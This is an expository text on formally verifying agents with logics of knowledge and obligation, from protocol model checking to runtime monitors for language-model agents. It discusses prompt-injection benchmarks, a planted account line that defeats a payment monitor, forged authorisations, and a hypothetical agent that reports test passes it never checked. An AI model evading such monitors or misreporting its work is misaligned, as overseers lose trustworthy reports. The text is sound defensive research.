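In *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*, Raimondi and Lomuscio check this protocol with two kinds of faulty receiver. One may fail to acknowledge a bit it has received, and the other may acknowledge a bit it hasn't received. The table shows the states for bit 0 with the second kind of receiver, leaving out the channel. It assumes that this receiver stays red after the fault, even if the bit arrives later.

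| State | Acknowledgement reached S? | R has | R's local state | R knows the bit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | no | nothing | green | no |
| w2 | no | 0 | green | yes |
| w3 | yes | 0 | green | yes |
| w4 | no | nothing | red | no |
| w5 | yes | nothing | red | no |
| w6 | no | 0 | red | yes |
| w7 | yes | 0 | red | yes |

A correct receiver can reach only w1, w2 and w3. At w5, S has received a false acknowledgement and stopped sending, so R will never get the bit.

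Let *ack* mean that S has received an acknowledgement, and let κ be K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1), "R knows the bit". In each case, the question is whether the formula is true in every reachable state:

| Formula | Correct receiver | May skip acknowledgements | May send false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ack → κ | yes | yes | no |
| ack → K_S κ | yes | yes | no |
| ack → K_R K_S κ | no | no | no |
| O_R(ack → κ) | yes | yes | yes |
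| ack → K_S^R κ | yes | yes | yes |

For a correct receiver, the answers match those in the earlier example, and w2 and w3 are the states that R can't tell apart. Skipped acknowledgements don't undermine S's knowledge, because any acknowledgement that arrives still comes from a receiver that has the bit.

With false acknowledgements, K_S κ and K_S^R κ differ. S can't tell w3, w5 and w7 apart, and κ is false at w5, so the step for K_S removes all three states. The step for K_S^R counts only the states where R is green. Of the three, R is green only at w3, where κ is true, so K_S^R κ is true at all three, even at w5, where R does not know the bit.

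The formula O_R(ack → κ) is also true, but it only describes the states in which R works correctly and doesn't imply that S knows anything. O_R(ack → K_S κ) is false because R works correctly at w3, but S still can't rule out w5 there.

Raimondi and Lomuscio ran their program on ack → K_S κ and ack → K_S^R κ for both faulty receivers and got the answers in the table. (Their printed protocol requires a receiver that has nothing to stay silent, which would make false acknowledgements impossible. The results fit the protocol they describe in words.) They count about 2,000 combinations of local states and actions, including unreachable ones, and square that to estimate the size of the whole model, with its relations, at about four million. The diagrams needed only about 1,000 nodes. Checking a formula took about 0.05 seconds on a 1.2 GHz processor, almost all of it spent building the model. *Bounded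 Model Checking for Deontic Interpreted Systems* adapts bounded search to the same operators and tests it on the same problem.

An engineer can also repair the system instead of assuming that R works. Lomuscio and Sergot add a controller, C, that blocks false acknowledgements before they reach S. After an acknowledgement, S knows, on the assumption that *C* works correctly, that R knows the bit. The formula for this is K_S^C κ. Adding the controller helps if C is simpler than R and easier to check.

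The team that reads the release agent's reports is in the sender's position. If the agent may report a pass without checking, the team can conclude from a report only that, if the agent is working correctly, it knows that the tests passed. A small program that blocks reports of a pass until the log shows a pass would act as the controller.

### Proving the result from axioms

The other way to establish such a formula is to prove it from axioms about the system. Governatori, Lomuscio and Sergot, in *A tableux system for Deontic Interpreted Systems*, do this for the same protocol. They use four axioms. S knows when an acknowledgement has arrived, S knows its own bit, R knows the bit once it has received it, and S gets an acknowledgement only if R has received the bit. Their method assumes that the conclusion is false and derives a contradiction, but a direct proof is shorter:

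| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ack ∧ bit = 0 | assumption |
| 2 | K_S ack | from 1, since S knows when an acknowledgement has arrived |
| 3 | K_S(bit = 0) | from 1, since S knows its own bit |
| 4 | K_S received | from 2, since ack → received is true in every state |
| 5 | K_S K_R(bit = 0) | from 3 and 4, since R knows a bit it has received |

If R can send false acknowledgements, ack → received is no longer true in every state, and only O_R(ack → received) still holds. Line 4 then becomes K_S^R received and line 5 becomes K_S^R K_R(bit = 0), which agrees with the model checker's result.

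The proof covers every system that satisfies the axioms, even one with infinitely many states, and it shows which assumption the fault violates. But someone has to establish that the system satisfies the axioms. A failed proof is also less informative than a failed model check, because it may produce a model of the axioms in which the conclusion is false, while the real system may have no such state.

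Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, point out that proofs usually need an expert and can be only partly automated. Model checking is automatic but can take a lot of time and memory. Testing is faster than either but covers only some possible runs. Dennis and colleagues chose model checking because they wanted a definite answer without an expert.

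### Checking the program itself

MCMAS needs a handwritten description of the agent, which may differ from the agent's program. AJPF, the tool that Dennis and colleagues built, runs the agent's program and checks the formula during the run. Whenever the program could continue in more than one way, AJPF tries one, then goes back and tries the others. It extends Java PathFinder, which does this for Java programs.

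AJPF is for programs in belief-desire-intention languages, in which a programmer writes an agent as a set of beliefs, goals and plans. An interpreter written in Java runs them. The formulas can use "always", "eventually" and five operators:

| Operator | True if |
|---|---|
| B(a, f) | f follows from a's stored beliefs by the interpreter's own rules |
| G(a, f) | f is one of a's goals |
| I(a, f) | f is one of a's goals and a has chosen a plan for it |
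| A(a, f) | f was the last action that changed the environment, and a performed it |
| P(f) | f is true in the environment and is something agents can perceive |

These operators behave more like atomic propositions than like modal boxes. AJPF evaluates B(a, f) by inspecting the agent, without considering any other state, so an agent believes only what its interpreter can derive. As with algorithmic knowledge, this avoids logical omniscience. The drawback is that the operators don't nest, so no formula can express that Bob believes that the agent believes something.

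AJPF has no operator for knowledge either, but the release agent's rule needs none if the check covers every run. It is enough to check that whenever a reports a pass, the tests have passed:

always (A(a, report) → P(passed))

As with the truth rule earlier, an agent that reports a pass correctly by luck in one run can make the same report falsely in another, and checking every run will find the false report. However, A(a, report) stays true until the next action that changes the environment, so if someone reruns the tests before then and they fail, the earlier report will wrongly count as false under the formula.

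### A leader for four satellites

In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster used AJPF on an agent that leads a formation of four satellites. The leader assigns each satellite a position and waits for replies. In the model, a message may or may not arrive each time the leader acts, so AJPF has to try every combination.

The first formula was that the leader never believes something bad has happened. The other formulas were the same claim under a growing list of conditions. One condition was that if the leader has told satellite 1 its position, the leader will eventually believe that satellite 1 is keeping that position. The researchers checked each formula with AJPF alone. They also had AJPF build the model and export it to Spin, a much faster model checker that doesn't run agent programs itself.

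| Conditions | AJPF alone | AJPF and Spin together | Spin's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 min 25 s | 5 min 19 s | 2 s |
| 1 | 5 min 54 s | 5 min 53 s | 3 s |
| 2 | 7 min 9 s | 6 min 32 s | 4 s |
| 3 | 8 min 50 s | 7 min 40 s | 6 s |
| 4 | 9 min 22 s | 8 min 37 s | 10 s |
| 5 | ran out of memory for the formula | 9 min 13 s | 22 s |

Running the program to build the model took nearly all the time. An engineer could build the model once, in about nine minutes, and then use Spin to check all six formulas in under a minute. AJPF alone took almost 37 minutes for the five formulas it could check.

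Program checking is slow because every step executes a lot of Java code. In one example, two robots collect and burn rubbish on a small grid. Dennis and colleagues report that AJPF took nine hours to explore 23,655 states. Earlier researchers had translated the robots' program into Spin's language, and Spin explored 333,413 states in 65 seconds. These times are old, but the difference between the methods is large.

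AJPF doesn't handle exact times either, so it can't check a rule such as "report a failure within an hour". *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) therefore uses two tools to check vehicles that drive in a close convoy. AJPF checks the decisions of one vehicle's agent, using a simplified model of the other vehicles, and Uppaal checks the timing of the whole convoy.

The satellite formulas also concern only what the leader *believes*, so a leader that ignored every warning would still satisfy them. To show that nothing bad happens, an engineer needs a formula about the environment, and the result then depends on how accurately the model represents that environment.

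### From the model back to the agent

A model checker checks only the model, so someone must separately show that the model matches the agent. An error in the model can easily hide one in the agent, as the careless release agent shows. Suppose the engineer starts every run at s3 because she only has records of tests that passed. The reachable states are then s1, s3, s5 and s6. The tests passed in all of them, so K_a p is true everywhere, and the program reports that the agent always obeys the rule. The agent is still careless, but the model no longer includes any failed tests that the agent could be unaware of.

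Checking the program removes one source of mismatch but leaves others. A robot's surroundings aren't a Java program, so checking the robot with AJPF requires writing an abstraction of them, as Dennis and colleagues note. The interpreter may also differ from the one programmers usually run, because AJPF uses its own versions.

The model of the environment can greatly affect the result. Dennis and colleagues also exported a model of an unmanned aircraft to Prism, a model checker that computes probabilities. The aircraft's radar detected a possible collision 90% of the time, and the probability that the aircraft would take evasive action was also 90%. In a fuller model with take-off, air traffic control and a navigation manager that could tell the aircraft to land or change course, the probability of evasive action fell to 30%. An aircraft that lands or turns for another reason doesn't count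 as taking evasive action, so the remaining 70% isn't the probability of a crash. Readers need to know what each model contained to interpret its figure.

The gap is widest for an agent built on a language model, because nobody can list its local states or write down its protocol. An engineer can still get a useful result by letting the modelled agent do anything at every step and checking the ordinary software around it. If a program that blocks unsupported reports enforces the rule for this unrestricted agent, it also enforces it for the real agent, because the real agent's runs are among those the model allows. The engineer then has to justify only her models of the blocking program, the log and what reaches the agent's context.

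This shortcut works for the release agent's rule because AG and K_a both concern *every* run or state of some kind, and removing some of them can't make such a claim false. It doesn't work for rules that require the agent not to know something, such as a password. An agent that could do anything might be unable to work out the password from what it sees, while the real agent might be able to, because it has fewer possible runs and can rule out more.

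## Checking the recorded behaviour of language-model agents

A faithful model of a language-model agent would have to include the agent's whole context and billions of weights, which is too much for a model checker to search. A model small enough to search leaves out most of what determines the agent's next step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on stating and enforcing rules for such agents. Fifteen of them check a plan before the agent carries it out, but most of these need a finite workflow laid out in advance, which doesn't exist when an agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one.

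Engineers therefore mostly check traces. A runtime monitor evaluates a formula on a trace as the trace grows, and can also check old traces. Costantini (2020) argues in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that learning agents need such checks even after passing every check before deployment, because nobody can predict all the events they will meet or the new goals they may form. A monitor needs no model of how the agent works, but it covers only the runs that took place, so a trace with no violations does not show that the agent will follow the rule next time.

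### From a trace to atoms

Tool calls supply do(a, α) once an engineer has decided which action each tool name counts as. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) sorted tools by keywords in their names, so a tool with "delete" or "purge" in its name counted as destructive. The keyword "ack", meant to catch approvals, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, and some tools that only read data counted as approvals or payments. Correcting these mistakes raised the share of successful attacks that the monitor caught in one benchmark from 61.6% to 70.1%. The researchers also labelled 54 tool names by hand, and the keywords matched 47 of those labels exactly.

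Someone has to interpret an agent's messages before they can supply say(a, φ). An engineer can avoid most of this work by making the agent choose from a fixed list. *Agentic System with Modal Logic for Autonomous Diagnostics* (Sulc and Hellert, 2025) does this for agents that look for faults in a simulated particle accelerator. The language model must choose the suspected system from options such as cooling, power or vacuum, and ordinary code turns its choice into an atom. The release agent could similarly have a report tool with the options "passed", "failed" and "not known".

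A trace doesn't show whether K_a φ is true, because that depends on which states the agent can't rule out, and a trace records only what happened. Sulc (2026) similarly points out in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* that a logged message does not establish that the recipient understood it, and a recorded approval does not establish that the reviewer had the authority to give it.

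### Evidence in place of knowledge

The usual solution is to replace "the agent knows that p" with a condition that a monitor can check:

> The trace contains evidence for p, and nothing since has undone it.

Past-time temporal logic expresses this with the operator S, "since". φ S ψ is true at an event if ψ was true at that event or an earlier one, and φ has been true at every event after it, up to and including the present one. Let *shown* be true at an event where a test result of "passed" reaches the agent. The evidence condition and the two rules for the release agent are then:

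- ev(p) = ¬do(a, edit) S shown
- say(a, p) → ev(p)
- do(a, deploy) → ev(p)

Here p must mean that the tests pass on the *current* code, because "the tests passed at some point" stays true after any edit. The rules are plain conditionals with no O, and the monitor reports a violation at any event where one of them is false.

Suppose the agent runs the tests, reads the result, changes the code, and then reports and deploys without running the tests again:

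| Event | What the agent does | *shown* | ev(p) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | runs the tests | false | false | no violation |
| 2 | reads "passed" | true | true | no violation |
| 3 | edits the code | false | false | no violation |
| 4 | says "the tests pass" | false | false | violation |
| 5 | deploys | false | false | violation |

The formula ev(p) is true now if *shown* is true now, or if ev(p) was true one event ago and the agent is not editing now. The monitor therefore only has to store whether ev(p) was true at the previous event, and does not have to reread the trace. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues use a formula of the same form for a smart building, where an agent may choose a temperature setting above 28 only if maintenance mode has come on and has not gone off since.

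The order of events can still mislead this monitor. If the agent runs the tests, edits the code and only then reads "passed", ev(p) is true although the result is about the old code. Requiring that the agent has not edited the code since the test run either solves this:

¬do(a, edit) S (shown ∧ (¬do(a, edit) S do(a, run)))

If there are several test runs, the monitor also has to match each result to its run. It is simpler to have every result record the version of the code that was tested. The evidence condition is then that the agent has seen a pass for the current version.

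### How evidence differs from knowledge

An agent can have evidence for p without knowing p. A colleague may have edited the code without the agent's trace recording it, or a test may pass or fail at random. The agent may have lost the log from its context since reading it. In all these cases ev(p) is true but K_a p is false, and the monitor misses a violation.

Evidence guarantees knowledge if ev(p) → p is true in every state that can occur and the agent's local state includes its whole trace. The trace determines whether ev(p) is true, so if ev(p) is true in one state, it is true in every state that the agent can't tell apart from it. Then p is true in all those states too, which means that K_a p is true. An engineer who relies on the monitor should check both assumptions, for instance by making sure that every edit to the code appears in the trace, whoever makes it.

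An agent can also have knowledge without evidence. It may have changed only a comment, undone its own edit, or heard from a reliable colleague that the tests pass on the new code. In these cases the monitor raises a false alarm, which the agent can usually clear by running the tests again. The team would prefer the monitor's answer when an agent "knows" the result only because it has the source code in memory. In that case ev(p) is false until the agent receives a result, so it still has to run the tests.

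### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested rules of this kind on existing records from AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an e-mail. STAC contains 483 recorded attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. The researchers wrote the formulas in metric first-order temporal logic, which adds quantifiers and time limits to operators such as S. Each of five rules requires earlier approval for one kind of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing settings and operating devices.

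| Records | Flagged | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks, at the harmful step | 347 | 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 36 | 123 | 29.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Across 22 models, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs. Four monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so the STAC figure is at least a correct evaluation of the formulas.

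The temporal part of the rules contributed almost nothing to these results. In AgentDojo the user writes only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve anything the agent proposes. "No risky action without an earlier approval" therefore has the same effect as "no risky action", and a list of forbidden tools would work equally well. By contrast, in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which the user keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before the agent changes anything.

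The monitor can also miss an attack by counting the agent's own tool call as an approval. Every chain in STAC is an attack. In one, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and carries out the deletion. The monitor counts the third call as an approval and does not flag the chain, although the call does not show that a person agreed to the deletion.

The history mattered more in a rule about payments. It flags a transfer only if the recipient has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data that the agent has read:

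transfer(x) ∧ ¬(at some earlier time, known(x))

In the banking tasks, the new rule flagged 24% of harmless runs and 70.0% of successful attacks. The rule against unapproved payments flagged 44% and 79.2%. The percentages for harmless runs are rough because there were only 25 such runs, but the direction of the change is certain because the new rule can only remove alarms.

### Rules about place and meaning

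*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) combines the temporal check with checks of where things are and what texts mean. In one scenario, an agent planning medical evacuations requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each step looks permissible by itself, but a free-text note in the cargo list mentions ammunition, and an aircraft carrying ammunition may not fly under the marking. To refuse the last step, a monitor has to keep a record of the marking, interpret the note and track the aircraft's position.

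In each of two military settings, all nine attacks succeeded without the monitor and none succeeded with it, and the monitor refused nothing in the harmless runs. When the monitor used only one or two of its three checks, a substantial share of the attacks succeeded. The researchers designed both the attacks and the rules, so these results are good evidence that the checks complement each other but weak evidence of how well the monitor would stop attacks designed by others. Only the temporal check ran on an established engine.

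Neither this monitor nor the AgentDojo study uses an operator for knowledge or obligation. In both papers, the word "obligations" refers to conditions on the trace or on the current state of the world.

### Permissions that carry obligations

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a policy engine that represents obligations explicitly. The engine converts each tool call and each message between agents into a subject, an action and a resource, then looks up the rules for that combination and refuses anything that no rule permits.

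A permission can carry an obligation. In one example, an agent may install software on a company computer, but must then notify the security officer. The engine includes this obligation in the result it returns for the installation. A separate component sets a deadline for the obligation and alerts someone if the agent misses it. The rules can also include a *dispensation*, which releases an agent from an obligation.

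A temporal monitor can also check this duty, by reporting a violation when an installation took place more than an hour ago and the agent has sent no notification since. The monitor needs a clock, because an agent that does nothing produces no event that would trigger an evaluation of the formula. AgenticRei's advantage is that it creates a separate record of the duty at the moment of installation, so the agent can see the duty and someone can cancel it.

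AgenticRei stores obligations as entries in a database. It still doesn't use the O of standard deontic logic, and it has no ideal states or principle D. If one rule forbids the export of regulated data and another permits it for agents with a credential from the compliance office, an explicit priority determines which applies, as with defeasible rules. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate the engine through examples. In preliminary measurements, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, though the prototype only simulates credential checks.

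Explicit obligations are unusual in this field. Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found that temporal logic was the most common formal basis, used in 13 of them (34%). The other categories are planning languages, theorem proving, graphs and automata, probabilities, and heuristics such as asking a language model to judge a plan. None of the categories is a logic of knowledge or obligation. The survey's percentages describe its sample better than the field, because a repeat of the search found ten eligible studies that the survey had missed.

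### Misread messages

A monitor that misreads a message evaluates the wrong atom. For example, "No failures in the tests I ran" may or may not count as a report that all the tests pass. Giving the agent a report tool with fixed options avoids this problem for official reports, but the agent can still write something misleading in an ordinary message.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues use four verdicts to handle uncertain readings: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated, and violated. A check that relies on a guess about what a text means can return only a "presumably" verdict. The overall verdict is the worst that any check returns. Operators choose whether the monitor refuses presumed violations or refers them to a person. For the release agent, the monitor could refuse a "passed" in the report tool if ev(p) is false, and refer doubtful messages to the team. The results for the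 military settings come from the stricter policy, which refuses presumed violations. The text check in those tests was a fixed list of cue words with no measured error rate, so "presumably" does not yet correspond to any probability.

This reply does not help if the harm lies entirely in a text's content. R-Judge is a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The five approval rules from the AgentDojo study flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harms such as bad advice or leaked private information, which leave no unusual pattern of tool calls.

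### Tool output as evidence

Suppose the release agent has a tool called "check tests" that passes the log to a second language model, which answers "all tests passed". The answer reaches the agent the same way the log would, so the monitor counts it as evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, call this *semantic laundering*. The system treats a poorly supported claim as well supported because it came through a trusted interface, although nobody has added an observation or a validated inference.

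They propose giving every tool one of three types. An *observer*, such as a sensor or a database query, reads the state of the world. A *computation*, such as sorting, transforms observations by a fixed procedure. A *generator*, such as a language model, produces new claims, and its output cannot count as an observation. In the release agent's formula, *shown* would then be true only when the result comes from the test program or from a computation on its output.

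Romanchuk and Bondar also present a theorem that circular justification is inevitable if a system treats the outputs of agents and tools alike and accepts them all as observations. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it correctly implies that a better second model would not fix the design. But their rule that a generator's output is always weak evidence seems too strict. A second model that has read the log has information that the agent lacks. If engineers have tested that model and found that it rarely misreads logs, its answer is decent evidence.

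An observer can accurately return text that an attacker wrote, so sorting tools into types is also not enough. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested this with their payment rule by planting a single line, formatted like an account entry, that named the attacker as a known recipient. This removed the alarm in 94% of 403 flagged runs. The attack also removed 99% of the alarms from a similar e-mail rule, which already accepted only tool output as evidence.

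The researchers then changed the rules to accept a recipient only from the answer to a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer removed any alarms, and the monitor caught as many attacks as before with no additional false alarms. The release agent's monitor should likewise accept "passed" only as the answer to a test run, not from a file the agent reads. An attacker who controls the test program could still get a false "passed" accepted.

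### Alarms that come too late

A monitor that replays old traces can't prevent anything. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues worked out when the first alarm would have come if the monitor had been running at the time:

| First alarm | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

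An alarm at the harmful call is early enough if the monitor is placed between the agent and its tools and can refuse the call. In the release example, such a monitor stops both the report and the deployment. The earlier alarms in the table are less impressive than they look because the same rules flag 29.3% of harmless runs, so harmless behaviour may have triggered an alarm that came before the harmful call.

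A call can also break a rule only through its effects. The monitor that Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues built therefore tries each call first on a copy of its model of the world, and allows the real call only if the outcome complies with the rules. This works only if the model predicts the effects correctly and every way of causing them passes through the monitor. In one of their tests, three tools could place records somewhere without triggering the rule about where records may go. In another, a forged authorisation satisfied a rule that should have stopped the agent.

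Even a timely refusal may not lead to a good outcome. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. In the simulations by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, by contrast, four out of five refused runs still ended in a permitted outcome. Each figure comes from a single study, and the tasks were quite different, so neither is strong evidence about agents in general. The release agent can easily comply by rerunning the tests, and the refusal message should include that option.

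### Learning the accessibility relation

Instead of using evidence as a stand-in for knowledge, one could try to learn from data which states an agent confuses. Sulc replaces each arrow in a possible-worlds model with a number A(w, v) between 0 and 1, for how far state v is accessible from state w. Formulas also get truth values between 0 and 1, and □φ at w is approximately the smallest value of

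1 − A(w, v) + φ(v)

over all states v, capped at 1. If φ is false at v and v is fully accessible, the value is 0. If v is inaccessible, it has no effect. Training adjusts the numbers until chosen formulas come out true. For example, suppose the arrows stand for permitted moves, and a car waiting at a red light may drive through it to degree 0.6. The rule "if the light is red, the car does not move" then holds only to degree 0.4. Training on the rule lowers the 0.6 to about 0.03.

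In one experiment on knowledge, four boxes stand on eight shelves, which gives 70 possible arrangements, and each robot's camera covers only some of the shelves. The program learned from the robots' statements about what they knew and did not know in 28 of the arrangements. It needed both kinds of statement because a model with no arrows makes every "I know" true, and a model with all possible arrows makes every "I don't know" true.

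When the arrows depended on one weight per shelf, the program learned exactly which shelves each camera covered in all five runs. It could then answer questions it had not been trained on, such as whether one robot knows that another knows what is on a shelf. When it learned every arrow separately, it got one robot's arrows right in 25 of the 28 arrangements with reports and in none of the other 42. In those 42, the arrows kept their low starting values, so the robot appeared to know everything.

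Assumptions about knowledge can also hide a fault. Sulc simulated a robot whose camera always showed one shelf as occupied. The relation learned for this robot failed principle T, as it should, because the robot had false beliefs. When training also rewarded relations that satisfy T, the robot's relation looked like that of a robot with a working camera.

In another experiment, the program learned which moves are permitted at a pedestrian crossing by observing drivers who obeyed the rules. It never flagged a car for entering on green with a pedestrian on the crossing when it had only these examples, because they didn't include that situation. Adding a written rule against such entries fixed the problem. But the program still caught only 29% of violations with a pedestrian one or two metres away, which the rule did not cover. Sulc calls these studies illustrations rather than benchmarks and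 notes that simpler methods often do as well.

Writing the model by hand has its own risks. Sulc and Hellert gave their diagnostic agents hand-built possible-worlds models and rules from experts, and the system found the right cause in all three simulated scenarios. One rule was supposed to keep the system from blaming a vacuum fault for a radio-frequency problem. As written, however, it rules out a radio-frequency fault as the root cause whenever there is a vacuum fault. The tests missed the mistake because the vacuum fault in the relevant scenario was too small for any agent to report.

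For the release agent, learning the arrows from its own statements would be circular, because the team wants to find out whether the agent knows what it says it knows. If the data contain only runs where the tests passed, an agent that always claims to know the result will look as if it does. Runs where the tests failed would expose the claim, but the team could see the false report without learning any arrows. Learned permissions have a similar weakness because they reflect what agents usually do in the recorded situations. They could help an engineer pick out unusual traces for a person to read, but any finding that the agent broke a rule should be based on the rule as the team wrote it.
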